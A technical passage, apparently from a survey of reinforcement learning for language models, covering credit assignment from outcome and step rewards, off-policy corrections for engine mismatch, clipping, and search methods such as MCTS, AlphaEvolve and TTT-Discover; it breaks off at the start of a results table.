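Lightman and colleagues attribute their result to credit assignment. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so learning that a solution is wrong gives little information compared with learning where its first error is. Yet Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps.

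Their theorem concerns a fixed dataset of N outputs, each with H steps and only a total reward. The method looks for a step reward function whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible, by least squares. It then fills in the missing step rewards and hands the data to any algorithm that requires them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in a policy's estimated expected reward is at most a constant times

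H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / N).

Here |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C is a coverage ratio, the largest ratio over all states and actions between how often the policy takes that action in that state and how often the action occurs in that state in the data.

The proof shows that when a fit to totals overrates one step and underrates another, the errors don't change which path is better, provided the data visits the state between them often. Suppose two different beginnings lead to the same state and two different endings leave it. If the totals are right for all four combinations, both beginnings must have the same error and both endings must have the opposite error. The errors therefore cancel when we compare the two beginnings with each other, or the two endings.

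Text generation weakens this argument. At the token level, the state is the whole text so far, so two different texts never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage ratio is then essentially a ratio of the probabilities of complete outputs. If the better policy doubles the probability of each of 100 token choices, that ratio is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Under the theorem, the two kinds of feedback are still comparable, but its guarantee is then of no practical use.

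The theorem is consistent with the 2023 experiment for two other reasons. First, N must grow as H³ to keep the error bound constant, so ten times as many steps may require a thousand times as much data, while Lightman and colleagues compared the two kinds of label at equal amounts. Second, their step labels contained extra information. The theorem compares step rewards with the sum of those same rewards, but a person who rejects bad reasoning behind a correct answer adds information that checking the answer doesn't provide. Jia and colleagues suspect that any observed gap comes from weak algorithms, but given the factor of H³ in the bound, a shortage of data is just as plausible.

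The guarantee also changes when the model collects its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from total rewards if one fixed distribution can cover everything the candidate policies might visit. The paper also constructs a two-step problem in which learning from totals takes a number of samples exponential in d, the number of dimensions of the reward function, while known methods with step rewards need only about d². The natural online version of the least-squares method, which fits a reward model first and then explores, can fail outright because a wrong reward model may keep the policy away from the data that would correct it. The paper's algorithm therefore fits rewards and values together.

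### Advantages are safe as step rewards, Q-values are not

Many systems compute step rewards from sampled continuations. Jia and colleagues show that the choice of which quantity to use as the reward matters. The *Q-value* of a step is the expected final reward after taking it, which for text is the value of the text with the step added. The *advantage* is the Q-value minus the value of the text before the step.

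When each step's reward is its advantage, the rewards for an output add up to its final reward minus the value of the prompt, as in the worked example. The prompt's value is the same for every output, so the best policy for the step rewards is also the best policy for the original reward. This is true even if a much weaker model writes the continuations, because the intermediate values still cancel.

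Q-values do not cancel when summed over steps. In the worked example, they add up to 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.3 for a solution that failed, while a correct two-step solution whose value goes from 0.2 to 0.25 to 1 gets only 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. A policy trained on these totals would learn to stay longer in promising positions.

Outputs of equal length have the same problem. In the counterexample by Jia and colleagues, the first step leads to state b or state c. The second step earns 1 or 0 from b, and 2/3 or 1/2 from c. The policy that supplies the continuations goes to b and always picks the worse second step. Taking the better second step in each state gives:

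| First step leads to | Final reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Adding Q-values from several steps leads to choosing c, which loses a third of the achievable reward, while using advantages leads to choosing b. A policy gradient that weights each token only by its own Q-value under the current policy is still correct on average, because the Q-value differs from the advantage only by a baseline.

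PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, replaces the sum with a minimum, so the worst remaining step determines the value. High scores on easy steps then can't make up for an error.

### Step judgement from outcome training

Outcome rewards can train a model to judge individual steps without step labels in the training data. Fan and colleagues had a model read a problem and a candidate solution, write out its reasoning, label each step as valid or invalid, and then judge whether the whole solution was correct. The reward was 1 if the final verdict was right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the model's step labels. They trained the model using GRPO with 3,200 solutions.

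On ProcessBench, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model built for long reasoning improved from 60.3 to 85.2. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model, trained on step labels from sampled continuations and a stronger model, scored 78.3. Written reasoning was essential, since training raised a sibling model's score by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning but only 0.7 points when it gave labels without reasoning.

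Fan and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. In bits, the information that the written reasoning contains about the true step labels is at least

(uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning) − (entropy of the verdict's error rate) − (uncertainty about the outcome given the step labels).

If the two outcomes are equally likely before the model reasons, the verdict is wrong 10% of the time, and the step labels fully determine the outcome, the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits. If the step labels leave half a bit of uncertainty about the outcome, the bound falls to 0.03 bits. Reasoning could satisfy the bound by establishing only that an error exists somewhere, so the evidence that models learn to locate errors comes from the experiments.

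The experiments also show the method's limits. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not been trained for long reasoning, soon became better at judging outcomes, but its judgements of individual steps peaked early and then got worse. On agent runs, where a failure may come from an action the agent never took, accuracy in finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points across three models. Better error-finding hardly helped with selection. When the 4-billion-weight reasoning model chose among eight solutions, training raised its average accuracy only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

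### Credit for turns in agent runs

VinePPO's continuations are much harder to generate for agents. Restarting from turn 30 means restoring files, browser sessions and databases, which can take seconds or minutes, and a live website may have changed. The agent methods in Zhang's survey therefore use evidence that is easier to obtain.

AgentPRM trains a critic with bootstrapped targets and reports eight times the sample efficiency of labelling by continuations. GiGPO compares runs that pass through the same state, such as the same page of an online shop, and gives an action credit for doing better than the other actions taken there. This adds almost no computation and, in the original experiments, beat GRPO on household tasks and simulated shopping. But it depends on states recurring, and runs that reach the same page may have different histories. CARL updates the policy only at actions where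 the model was uncertain. It matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates, though that doesn't mean 72% fewer runs, and the actions the model is uncertain about aren't always important.

For agents that gather information, the environment may provide a measure of progress. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) trained an agent to find a secret number between 1 and 100 by asking questions. The main reward for each turn was the fraction of remaining candidates that the answer eliminated. Asking whether the number is even eliminates half of them, but asking next whether it is odd eliminates none, so the second question earns a main reward of zero even if the agent goes on to win. The method compares each turn's reward with the rewards at the same turn in parallel runs, so it needs no extra rollouts. The comparison is approximate because the agent has different information in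 each run by then.

A model with 1.5 billion weights trained this way solved the game about as often as leading commercial models, and it learned substantially faster than with GRPO. Nath and colleagues also prove that no function of a run's total reward can recover each turn's credit if the same total can arise from decisions with different advantages. The noise from training on totals therefore can't be removed afterwards without information from inside the run, although such training isn't wrong on average. The approach suits tasks where a program can list the remaining possibilities, which most research or programming tasks don't allow.

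Counterfactual methods estimate how a run would have ended if one turn had been different. C3 replaces a turn with a default action, has a language model estimate the resulting reward, and subtracts that estimate from the actual reward. This avoids rerunning the environment, but the credit is only as accurate as the model's estimate. The credit also depends on the default action. For example, a mediocre web search would get positive credit if the default is to do nothing, but negative credit if the default is a good search. For teams of agents, SHARP averages such contributions over sampled subsets of the team and reports an average improvement of 14.1% over other multi-agent methods.

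### When credit is causal

Zhang sets out when such a number measures a causal effect. The effect of an action is the expected reward after taking it minus the expected reward after a stated alternative. Both actions must start from the same state and be followed by the same policy, time limit and verifier. If a program can restore that state and run both actions repeatedly, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the effect. VinePPO comes close to this for plain text, using a fresh draw from the model as the alternative. Even then, feeding a text back in may not reproduce the model's exact internal state. Zhang recommends running nominally identical branches several times to see how much they differ.

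With recorded runs alone, even the sign of the credit may be impossible to determine. In Zhang's example, a hidden variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the action always equals it, and the reward is always 1. One could imagine logs from an operator who checked a server's status before choosing tool 0 or tool 1, with the status missing from the log. Two different worlds would produce exactly the same log:

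| Hidden status | Tool used | Reward | Reward from the other tool, world 1 | Reward from the other tool, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, tool 1 always works and tool 0 works half the time, so choosing tool 1 has an effect of +1/2. In world 2 the effect is −1/2. The last two columns never appear in the log, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish the two worlds. A language model that reads the log and predicts what would have happened otherwise can't distinguish them either.

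The example does not undermine ordinary policy gradients, because the policy samples its actions with probabilities that depend only on the recorded text. A hidden status can't influence the choice in any other way, so comparisons between actions are fair on average, even when much of the environment is hidden. Comparisons can mislead when the logs come from people or other agents who knew more than the log contains, or when a judge explains a single run after the fact. Zhang treats scores from critics, process reward models and judges as proxies until someone has checked them against restored runs. Unchecked scores may still be useful for training.

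### How fair are the comparisons?

The gains reported for these methods come from different models, tasks and budgets, so they can't be ranked against each other. Zhang also examined how 42 of the papers tested their own methods:

| Practice | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Compared with a method that gives one score per run | 40 |
| Tested the credit method separately from other changes | 39 |
| Fully matched model, data and budget | 19 |
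| Gave a figure for the method's extra cost | 21 |
| Repeated the training to measure uncertainty | 10 |
| Reported no uncertainty at all | 21 |

Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training runs. The 42 papers include many of the field's best-known methods, but they are not a random sample of the field.

The lack of comparisons at a fixed compute budget matters most, because finer credit usually takes extra computation that could be used to generate more outputs instead. According to Zhang, no paper has systematically tested which use of the budget is better. Zhang conjectures that generating more outputs works better for short reasoning tasks and that better credit assignment works better for long agent runs. For the 1,000-token solution with ten steps, a fair test would let GRPO generate about 45 outputs for every one that VinePPO scores with eight continuations per step.

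## Limiting the size and staleness of updates

The score-function gradient is an average over outputs drawn from the current policy. Once an update changes the weights, every output generated before it comes from an older policy. Discarding those outputs would be correct but wasteful, because a long text takes a long time to generate no matter how many machines share the work. Most systems therefore split a large batch into mini-batches and make one update with each. By the last mini-batch, the model is several updates ahead of the policy that generated the outputs. Asynchronous systems generate and train at the same time, so the weights can change partway through an output.

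### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Even with identical weights, the policy that generates the text can differ slightly from the one being trained. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the text, and a training engine such as FSDP or Megatron then recomputes the token probabilities for backpropagation. The two engines use different low-level code and often different number formats. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example from a 4-bit format, in which (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. The order can change with the number of texts an engine processes at once.

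These differences alone can make training fail. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares vLLM with a purpose-built engine that matches the trainer's probabilities exactly. Both runs trained a 30-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE and made one update per batch, so the outputs were never stale. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matching engine, the reward reached 0.753 and the score reached 0.534.

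### Importance ratios

An importance ratio corrects for sampling from the wrong policy. Suppose an update raises C's probability in the toy case from 0.15 to 0.20. The old samples contain C 15% of the time, so each one should count 0.20/0.15 = 1.33 times. For a long text, write μ for the policy that generated it and π for the policy in training. The token-level ratio is

rₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / μ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

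and the output-level ratio, π(y | x)/μ(y | x), is the product of the token-level ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split each token's ratio into two factors:

rₜ = (π_old/μ) · (π/π_old).

Here π_old is the training engine's probability under the weights that generated the text. The first factor measures the mismatch between the engines and the second measures staleness.

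Multiplying each reward by the output-level ratio would give the exact expected reward, but a product of thousands of ratios varies too much to be usable. Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, show why most methods can use token-level ratios instead. Write each ratio as 1 + δₜ. The output-level ratio is then

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) … = 1 + Σδₜ + (products of two or more δs).

If every δ is small, the products of δs are negligible. The remaining terms differ from Σrₜ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient. The token-level objective, E[R · Σrₜ] over outputs from μ, is therefore a first-order approximation to the true objective.

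The approximation gets worse as outputs get longer. If every token has a ratio of 1.001:

| Tokens | Exact output-level ratio | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.105 | 1.100 |
| 1,000 | 2.72 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | about 21,900 | 11 |

This example overstates the problem, because in practice the ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel. But training on a successful output tends to raise the probabilities of its tokens together, and then the errors add up.

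A token-level ratio corrects only for the change in that token's probability, not for changes in how often the policy reaches that point or what it writes afterwards. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bounds the resulting error for rewards between 0 and 1 by 2T(T − 1)D², where T is the number of tokens and D is the largest share of probability that moves between tokens at any position. With 1,000 tokens and D = 0.001, the bound is about 2, twice the reward's range. This is a worst case, but it explains why long outputs need small updates.

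### Clipping

PPO limits updates by dropping a token's gradient once the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If the engine sampled a token at a probability of 0.30, its gradient can raise that probability until it passes 0.36 when the advantage is positive, or lower it until it falls below 0.24 when the advantage is negative. This clipping never blocks a move back towards the starting value, so a token with a positive advantage whose probability has fallen to 0.20 keeps its gradient. Updates from other tokens can still push the probability past these limits.

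Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio is a poor measure of change when the vocabulary is large. A rare token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, so PPO blocks it, although only 1% of the probability has moved. A common token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although 19% has moved. Their method, DPPO, instead blocks updates according to the absolute change in probability. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) points out that such methods improve only the measure of distance, since they still use the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update leads away from the old policy.

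Qi and colleagues also looked for the updates that make training collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already sometimes solve. Without any limit on updates, training collapsed. Blocking updates on tokens that had a negative advantage and whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 was alone enough to prevent this, although these were at most 0.5% of all updates. When they raised the threshold to 0.8, training collapsed again.

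### Ratios for whole outputs and softer limits

GSPO clips whole outputs instead of tokens. Glazyrina, Kryzhanovskiy and Ischenko (2026), in *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization*, give its ratio as

s = (π(y | x)/π_old(y | x))^(1/T),

the geometric mean of the token-level ratios. This matches the reward, which also covers the whole output, and limits the effect of outliers. One token with a ratio of 100 among 1,000 ordinary ones raises s by only 0.5%. The clipping range has to be much narrower than PPO's, because s reaches 1.2 for a 1,000-token text only when the true output-level ratio is about 10⁷⁹. When an output does leave the range, GSPO drops the gradient of every token in it.

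Soft limits shrink a token's gradient gradually. The method of Glazyrina and colleagues, SSPO, also takes a geometric mean over the output, but multiplies each token's gradient by

1 / (1 + (log r/τ)²).

With τ = 0.5, the factor is 0.88 at a ratio of 1.2, 0.34 at 2 and 0.01 at 100. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 91.6% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 84.5% for GRPO. The outputs had at most 512 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about long texts, where ratios cause the most trouble.

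*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li et al., 2026) accepts each old token with a probability proportional to its ratio. Accepted tokens follow the current policy, so they get a weight of 1, while rejected tokens keep their ordinary ratios. This can introduce bias, although the paper describes the change as free of bias, because the rejected tokens on their own no longer follow the old policy and their old ratios are therefore the wrong weights. The method still raised GRPO's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 49.1% to 52.6%. Accuracy fell as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 8 and then 16, with or without the method.

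### Correcting the engine mismatch

The exact ratio between the engines' probabilities gives an unbiased correction for each token choice, but a few tokens can dominate it. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that tokens with ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in one trained model. Truncated importance sampling replaces any ratio above a fixed cap, such as 2, with the cap. Yu and colleagues found that the fixed cap mostly affects unlikely tokens, because the same disagreement between the engines changes their ratios much more. Their own cap is 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the trainer's probability for the token, so it falls from 3.07 at p = 0.1 to 1.02 at p = 0.99.

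On one small model, this method averaged 34.8% across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 31.0% without correction, 31.4% with a fixed cap and 34.2% with IcePop, which drops tokens whose ratios fall outside a range. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the gain over no correction was only 1.6 points.

Marek and Ryabinin explain why small mismatches build up. Suppose every answer in the toy case earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn, and training uses no baseline. The trainer gives C a probability of 0.15, but rounding raises it to 0.16 in the inference engine. The samples then contain C slightly too often, and the average update to C's logit is 0.16 − 0.15 = +0.01 instead of zero. This moves the model towards the inference engine's version of it. When the inference engine loads the new weights, it adds its rounding error again.

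The proposed remedy, score centering, subtracts the average gradient under the inference engine's token probabilities, which makes the update in this example exactly zero. With very coarse rounding in the inference engine, a 30-billion-parameter model reached 30% training accuracy with score centering, 12% with a fixed cap and less than 5% with every other method. In smaller experiments, PPO's clipping kept training stable when the inference engine received new weights only every 64 updates, but not when the engines rounded differently, so the mismatch still has to be corrected when clipping is used.

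### What a KL penalty adds

Clipping can only remove a gradient, whereas a KL penalty adds one that pulls the policy back. The penalty introduced at the start limits the policy's total distance from the reference policy. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye et al., 2026) instead penalises distance from the policy that generated the current outputs. That policy changes whenever the inference engine receives new weights, so this penalty limits how fast the trained policy can move but not how far it can eventually go.

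For a token with an advantage of 1, a ratio cap of 2 and β = 0.05, the gradient's weight is

min(r, 2) − 0.05 · r · log r.

It is 1.93 at a ratio of 2, reaches zero at about 15, and is −21 at 100, so the penalty barely affects small changes but strongly reverses extreme ones.

Bai and colleagues also compare training to best-of-n sampling in an idealised setting with pass/fail rewards. They analyse how many times the inference engine needs new weights before a single sample does nearly as well as best-of-n. This number doesn't depend on output length when the penalty is used, but their bound without the penalty grows in proportion to length.

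In the experiments, adding the penalty to score centering changed a dense model's mathematics accuracy by less than a percentage point. The gains came in tasks where an action changes what the agent can do next. When capped ratios were also added, the method had the best average score on all six such tasks, and beat score centering by 14.3% on AppWorld, which tests the use of software applications. One likely reason is that a useful action looks worthless if the old policy rarely took advantage of it afterwards.

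### The Qwen experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested these ideas on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts the router picks, and thus the token's probability.

The model trained on 4,096 mathematics problems, with pass/fail rewards and outputs of up to 32,768 tokens. The inference engine used 8-bit numbers and the trainer used 16-bit numbers, a mismatch chosen to make the test hard. Every update used 1,024 outputs and advantages computed from group averages. The experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

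With one update per batch, a plain policy gradient with token-level ratios was the most stable method and gave the best results. Without the ratios, training soon collapsed and entropy dropped sharply. Dividing each output's loss by its length, as GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered the scores, because it breaks the first-order approximation.

With several updates per batch, training also needed clipping and *routing replay*, which records the experts chosen for each token and reuses them during the updates. The recorded choices can come from the training engine or the inference engine.

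| Updates per batch | What worked best |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ratios alone; routing replay brought no gain |
| 2 | Clipping, with the training engine's routing |
| 4 or 8 | Clipping, with the inference engine's routing |

Replay helps because the probabilities in the ratio are then computed with the same experts before and after an update. But it biases the target, because the gradient improves a model with fixed experts, while the model in use selects its own. Replaying the training engine's choices causes no bias in the first update of a batch, because the weights haven't changed yet. Replaying the inference engine's choices biases every update but reduces the mismatch between the engines. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this benefit outweighs the bias only when outputs are very stale, which would explain the results in the table.

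Other experiments don't fully support this recipe. Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit inference engine and no correction, and it stayed stable for 800 steps. They suggest that mild mismatches just take longer to cause a collapse. Zheng and colleagues also clip against π_old, the probability recomputed by the trainer, but this method collapsed when Qi and colleagues tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Clipping by absolute change from the inference engine's own probabilities was stable in the same test. DPPO without routing replay beat GRPO with it on the 30-billion-parameter base model that Zheng and colleagues started from, so routing replay may be necessary only with PPO's kind of clipping.

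### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy drops sharply | Missing or faulty correction for the engine mismatch | Check that the ratios use the probabilities recorded by the inference engine |
| KL divergence between the engines rises | Low precision or different expert routing | Use the same number format in both engines; replay the routing |
| Fraction of clipped tokens rises | Stale outputs or too high a learning rate | Make fewer updates per batch |
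| Reward suddenly collapses | A few extreme updates, or drift that has built up | Return to an earlier checkpoint and make one update per batch |

If the reward still collapses with one update per batch, staleness isn't the cause, and the engines are the next thing to check. Clipped tokens in the first update after sampling also suggest a problem with the engines, because the weights haven't changed yet. A gradual fall in entropy has a different cause, which is that training that favours successful outputs also makes the model's outputs less varied.

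A KL divergence computed from the trainer's probabilities alone can be misleadingly low. In one run in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, such estimates stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. The program has to compare the trainer's probabilities directly with the inference engine's, and it helps to record the largest difference in each batch as well as the average. The training reward measures the policy that generated the outputs. Bai and colleagues found that when the inference engine rarely receives new weights, this reward may not reveal a decline in the model being trained, so the latest weights need their own regular test on held-out prompts.

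## Searching from partial and earlier outputs

Best-of-n starts every sample from the prompt, even if an earlier attempt got most of the way to a solution. Search keeps promising attempts, finished or unfinished, and generates more outputs from them, so it helps only if it can distinguish good starting points from bad ones. In the earlier example, a four-step solution has a sign error in its third step. The model succeeds 20% of the time from the prompt, so at least one of two fresh samples is correct 36% of the time. After the useful substitution in step 1, the model's chance of success is 60%, and at least one of two samples that continue from there is correct 84% of the time. If both samples instead continue from text that contains the sign error, each has a 10% chance, and at least one is correct only 19% of the time.

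### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search keeps its starting points in a tree. The root is the prompt, and every other node extends the text of its parent. Each node records how many times the search has visited it and the average result of those visits. One round has four steps:

1. *Select.* Starting at the root, move repeatedly to the child with the highest score until reaching a node without children. The score is the child's average result plus a bonus that is larger for rarely visited children.
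2. *Expand.* Generate one or more continuations of that node and add them to the tree.
3. *Evaluate.* Estimate the value of a new node, either by finishing the text and scoring it or with a critic.
4. *Back up.* Add the result to the records of every node on the path back to the root. A node with four visits and an average of 0.50 that receives a result of 1 now has five visits and an average of 0.60.

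For text, a node can be a token, a reasoning step or a whole solution:

| Node | What a branch adds | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One token | A vocabulary of 50,000 allows 2.5 billion two-token continuations |
| Reasoning step | A sentence or paragraph | Unfinished reasoning is hard to score |
| Whole solution | A revision of a complete text or program | Every branch needs a full generation and a full test |

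Sampling a few candidates per step makes the tree smaller, but four candidates at each of ten steps still give about a million paths. If each node is a whole solution, the verifier can score every node, so the search needs no critic.

### Why search worked for AlphaZero

AlphaZero, the program in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), learned board games from random initial weights and outperformed Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. For each position, its network gives a probability for every move and an estimate of the game's outcome. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the probabilities limit how many moves the search considers at each position, and the outcome estimate limits how far ahead it has to look.

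The search returns a better policy than the network's own. Suppose the network gives two moves equal probability, but the search finds that one leads to better positions and spends 600 of its 800 visits there. Playing moves in proportion to their visits then selects the better one 75% of the time. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards these visit shares and its outcome estimates towards the actual results of the games, so the next search starts from a stronger network. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) calls such a search a policy improvement operator if its value estimates are accurate enough.

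That condition is harder to meet with text. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Different orders of moves can also lead to the same chess position, so the search can combine results from several paths, which it can't do with text. One-pass critics are also poor at telling good continuations from bad ones, as Shan and colleagues found.

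*OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a weak critic reduces the gain from search. A 1.7-billion-weight model restarted its mathematics solutions from up to 15 chosen points. The expected reward rose by 0.119 when the true reward guided the choices, but by 0.025, about a fifth as much, when a trained critic did.

Even with the true reward, search had only a modest advantage over independent sampling. Across 902 problems, a search with eight rollouts found a correct answer 75.6% of the time, compared with 73.0% for eight independent samples. With 128 rollouts, the figures were 82.6% and 80.8%. The critic-guided search, which had to choose an answer by majority vote, beat independent sampling by about one percentage point at both budgets.

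### Tree search inside policy-gradient training

Lu and colleagues also use the search to collect training data. Their method restarts an output from the point where the critic's value most exceeds the output's final reward. In the sign-error example, the value is 0.6 after both step 1 and step 2, and the final reward is 0, so the estimated gain is 0.6 in both cases. The method divides this gain by a power of the remaining length, which favours the later point, just before the error. The current policy generates every new continuation, so the new tokens need no importance ratios.

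Branching does distort the gradient in another way. If three continuations share a beginning, adding up their gradients counts the endings three times and the beginning once. The method therefore gives each ending a weight of one third. In a test, as the number of extra continuations rose to 15, the relative bias of the gradient grew from 0.13 to 0.49 without the weights and stayed at about 0.12 to 0.13 with them.

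The weights remove the distortion only if the program chooses where to branch before the outcomes are known. Suppose it takes a second sample only when the first one fails, and then averages the two rewards. In the toy case, the expected result is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.28, although the true success rate is 0.20. Search methods are designed to choose branches based on outcomes, so some bias remains. Lu and colleagues accept this bias to find more rare successes.

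They trained four Qwen3 models with 4,096 rollouts per update for 400 updates. Average accuracy over the 902 problems was 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points higher than with PPO at the same number of rollouts, and pass@32 was 0.4 to 2.3 points higher. The trained models answered without search, so the improvement was in the policy itself. On the strongest model, DAPO's average accuracy was about the same (68.9% versus 68.8%).

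### Evolving complete programs

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) searches over complete programs and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. A person supplies a description of the task, an initial program and an evaluator that scores programs. In each round, AlphaEvolve prompts the model with earlier programs from a database, and the model proposes changes to the code. The evaluator runs the changed program, and AlphaEvolve adds it to the database if it scores well. According to Google DeepMind (2025), a fast Gemini model supplies many ideas and a slower, stronger one supplies better ones.

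A database that kept only the highest-scoring programs would soon fill up with near copies. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two techniques that preserve variety. Island models keep several populations that evolve mostly apart. MAP-Elites sorts programs by traits such as length and complexity and keeps the best of each kind, so a short program is compared only with other short programs.

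AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's algorithm in this setting. It also produced a better scheduling algorithm for Google's data centres. These results show that the whole system works, but not how much the evolutionary part contributes.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source code-evolution system, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and a simple sequential method did so on six. The sequential method puts randomly chosen earlier programs in the prompt, requiring only that they ran successfully and ignoring their scores. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain.

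The problem's formulation mattered more than the search method. On one inequality, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. Hints in the prompt also had a large effect. ShinkaEvolve found the best known result for packing circles in all three runs when the prompt included expert advice, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

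*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four such systems. It typically took six revisions to get from the initial program to the best one on mathematical tasks, and four on programming contests. Most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program. Best-of-n also discards all but one output, so this alone isn't a fault. However, about 30% of the lines of code added during the runs exactly restored lines that the system had deleted earlier, which is a clearer sign of waste.

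### TTT-Discover

With a frozen model, the search can improve only the prompts. TTT-Discover, the method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), also trains the model on its own attempts at the one problem to be solved. The goal is a single record-breaking solution, so the trained model's average performance and its performance on other problems don't matter.

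The method keeps an archive of earlier solutions and chooses which to revise with a version of PUCT, the selection rule in AlphaZero's tree search:

score(s) = Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T)/(1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the highest reward among the direct revisions of solution s, or the reward of s itself if it has none yet. P(s) is a prior that depends on the rank of s in the archive. The count n(s) is the number of times the search has revised s or any of its descendants, T is the total number of revision rounds, and c sets the weight of exploration. The full rule also multiplies the second term by the range of rewards in the archive, taken as 1 here. With c = 1 and T = 12:

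| Solution | Q | Visits | Prior | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 1/2 | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The search revises solution 2, even though solution 1 has the higher reward. If no revision is an improvement and we ignore the new solutions, the search next revises solution 1 twice and then revises solution 3.

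AlphaZero's Q is the average result of a move. TTT-Discover uses the maximum because only the best solution counts. If four revisions of one program score 0, 0, 0 and 0.95, their average is 0.24, so averaging would rank that program below one whose revisions all score 0.5. Using the maximum ranks it higher. To keep some variety, TTT-Discover never revises a solution in the same batch as one of its ancestors or descendants.

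The training objective also favours exceptional results. Instead of the expected reward, TTT-Discover maximises the entropic objective

log E[exp(βR)].

Suppose one policy always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.5 nine times in ten and 1.0 the rest of the time. The first policy has the higher expected reward, 0.60 to 0.55. With β = 10, the second has the higher entropic objective, 0.78 to 0.60 after dividing by β to put it on the scale of rewards. This scaled objective approaches the expected reward as β approaches zero, and the maximum reward as β grows.

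In the policy gradient, the advantage of an output becomes exp(βR) divided by the average of exp(βR), minus 1. A fixed β works poorly because one lucky output can dominate the update early in training, and all the advantages shrink towards zero later, when improvements are tiny. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each group of outputs until the KL divergence between the reward-based weights and equal weights is log 2. This limits any output in a group of 64 to about 31% of the total weight.

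### Results and what produced them

Each run had 50 training steps. At each step, gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion weights, wrote 64 revisions of each of eight solutions, which made 512 rollouts per step and 25,600 per run. Training changed only a small set of added weights. A run cost about $500, or about two cents per rollout. For comparison, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran best-of-25,600 with the same model.

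| Problem | Better | Best human | Best-of-25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
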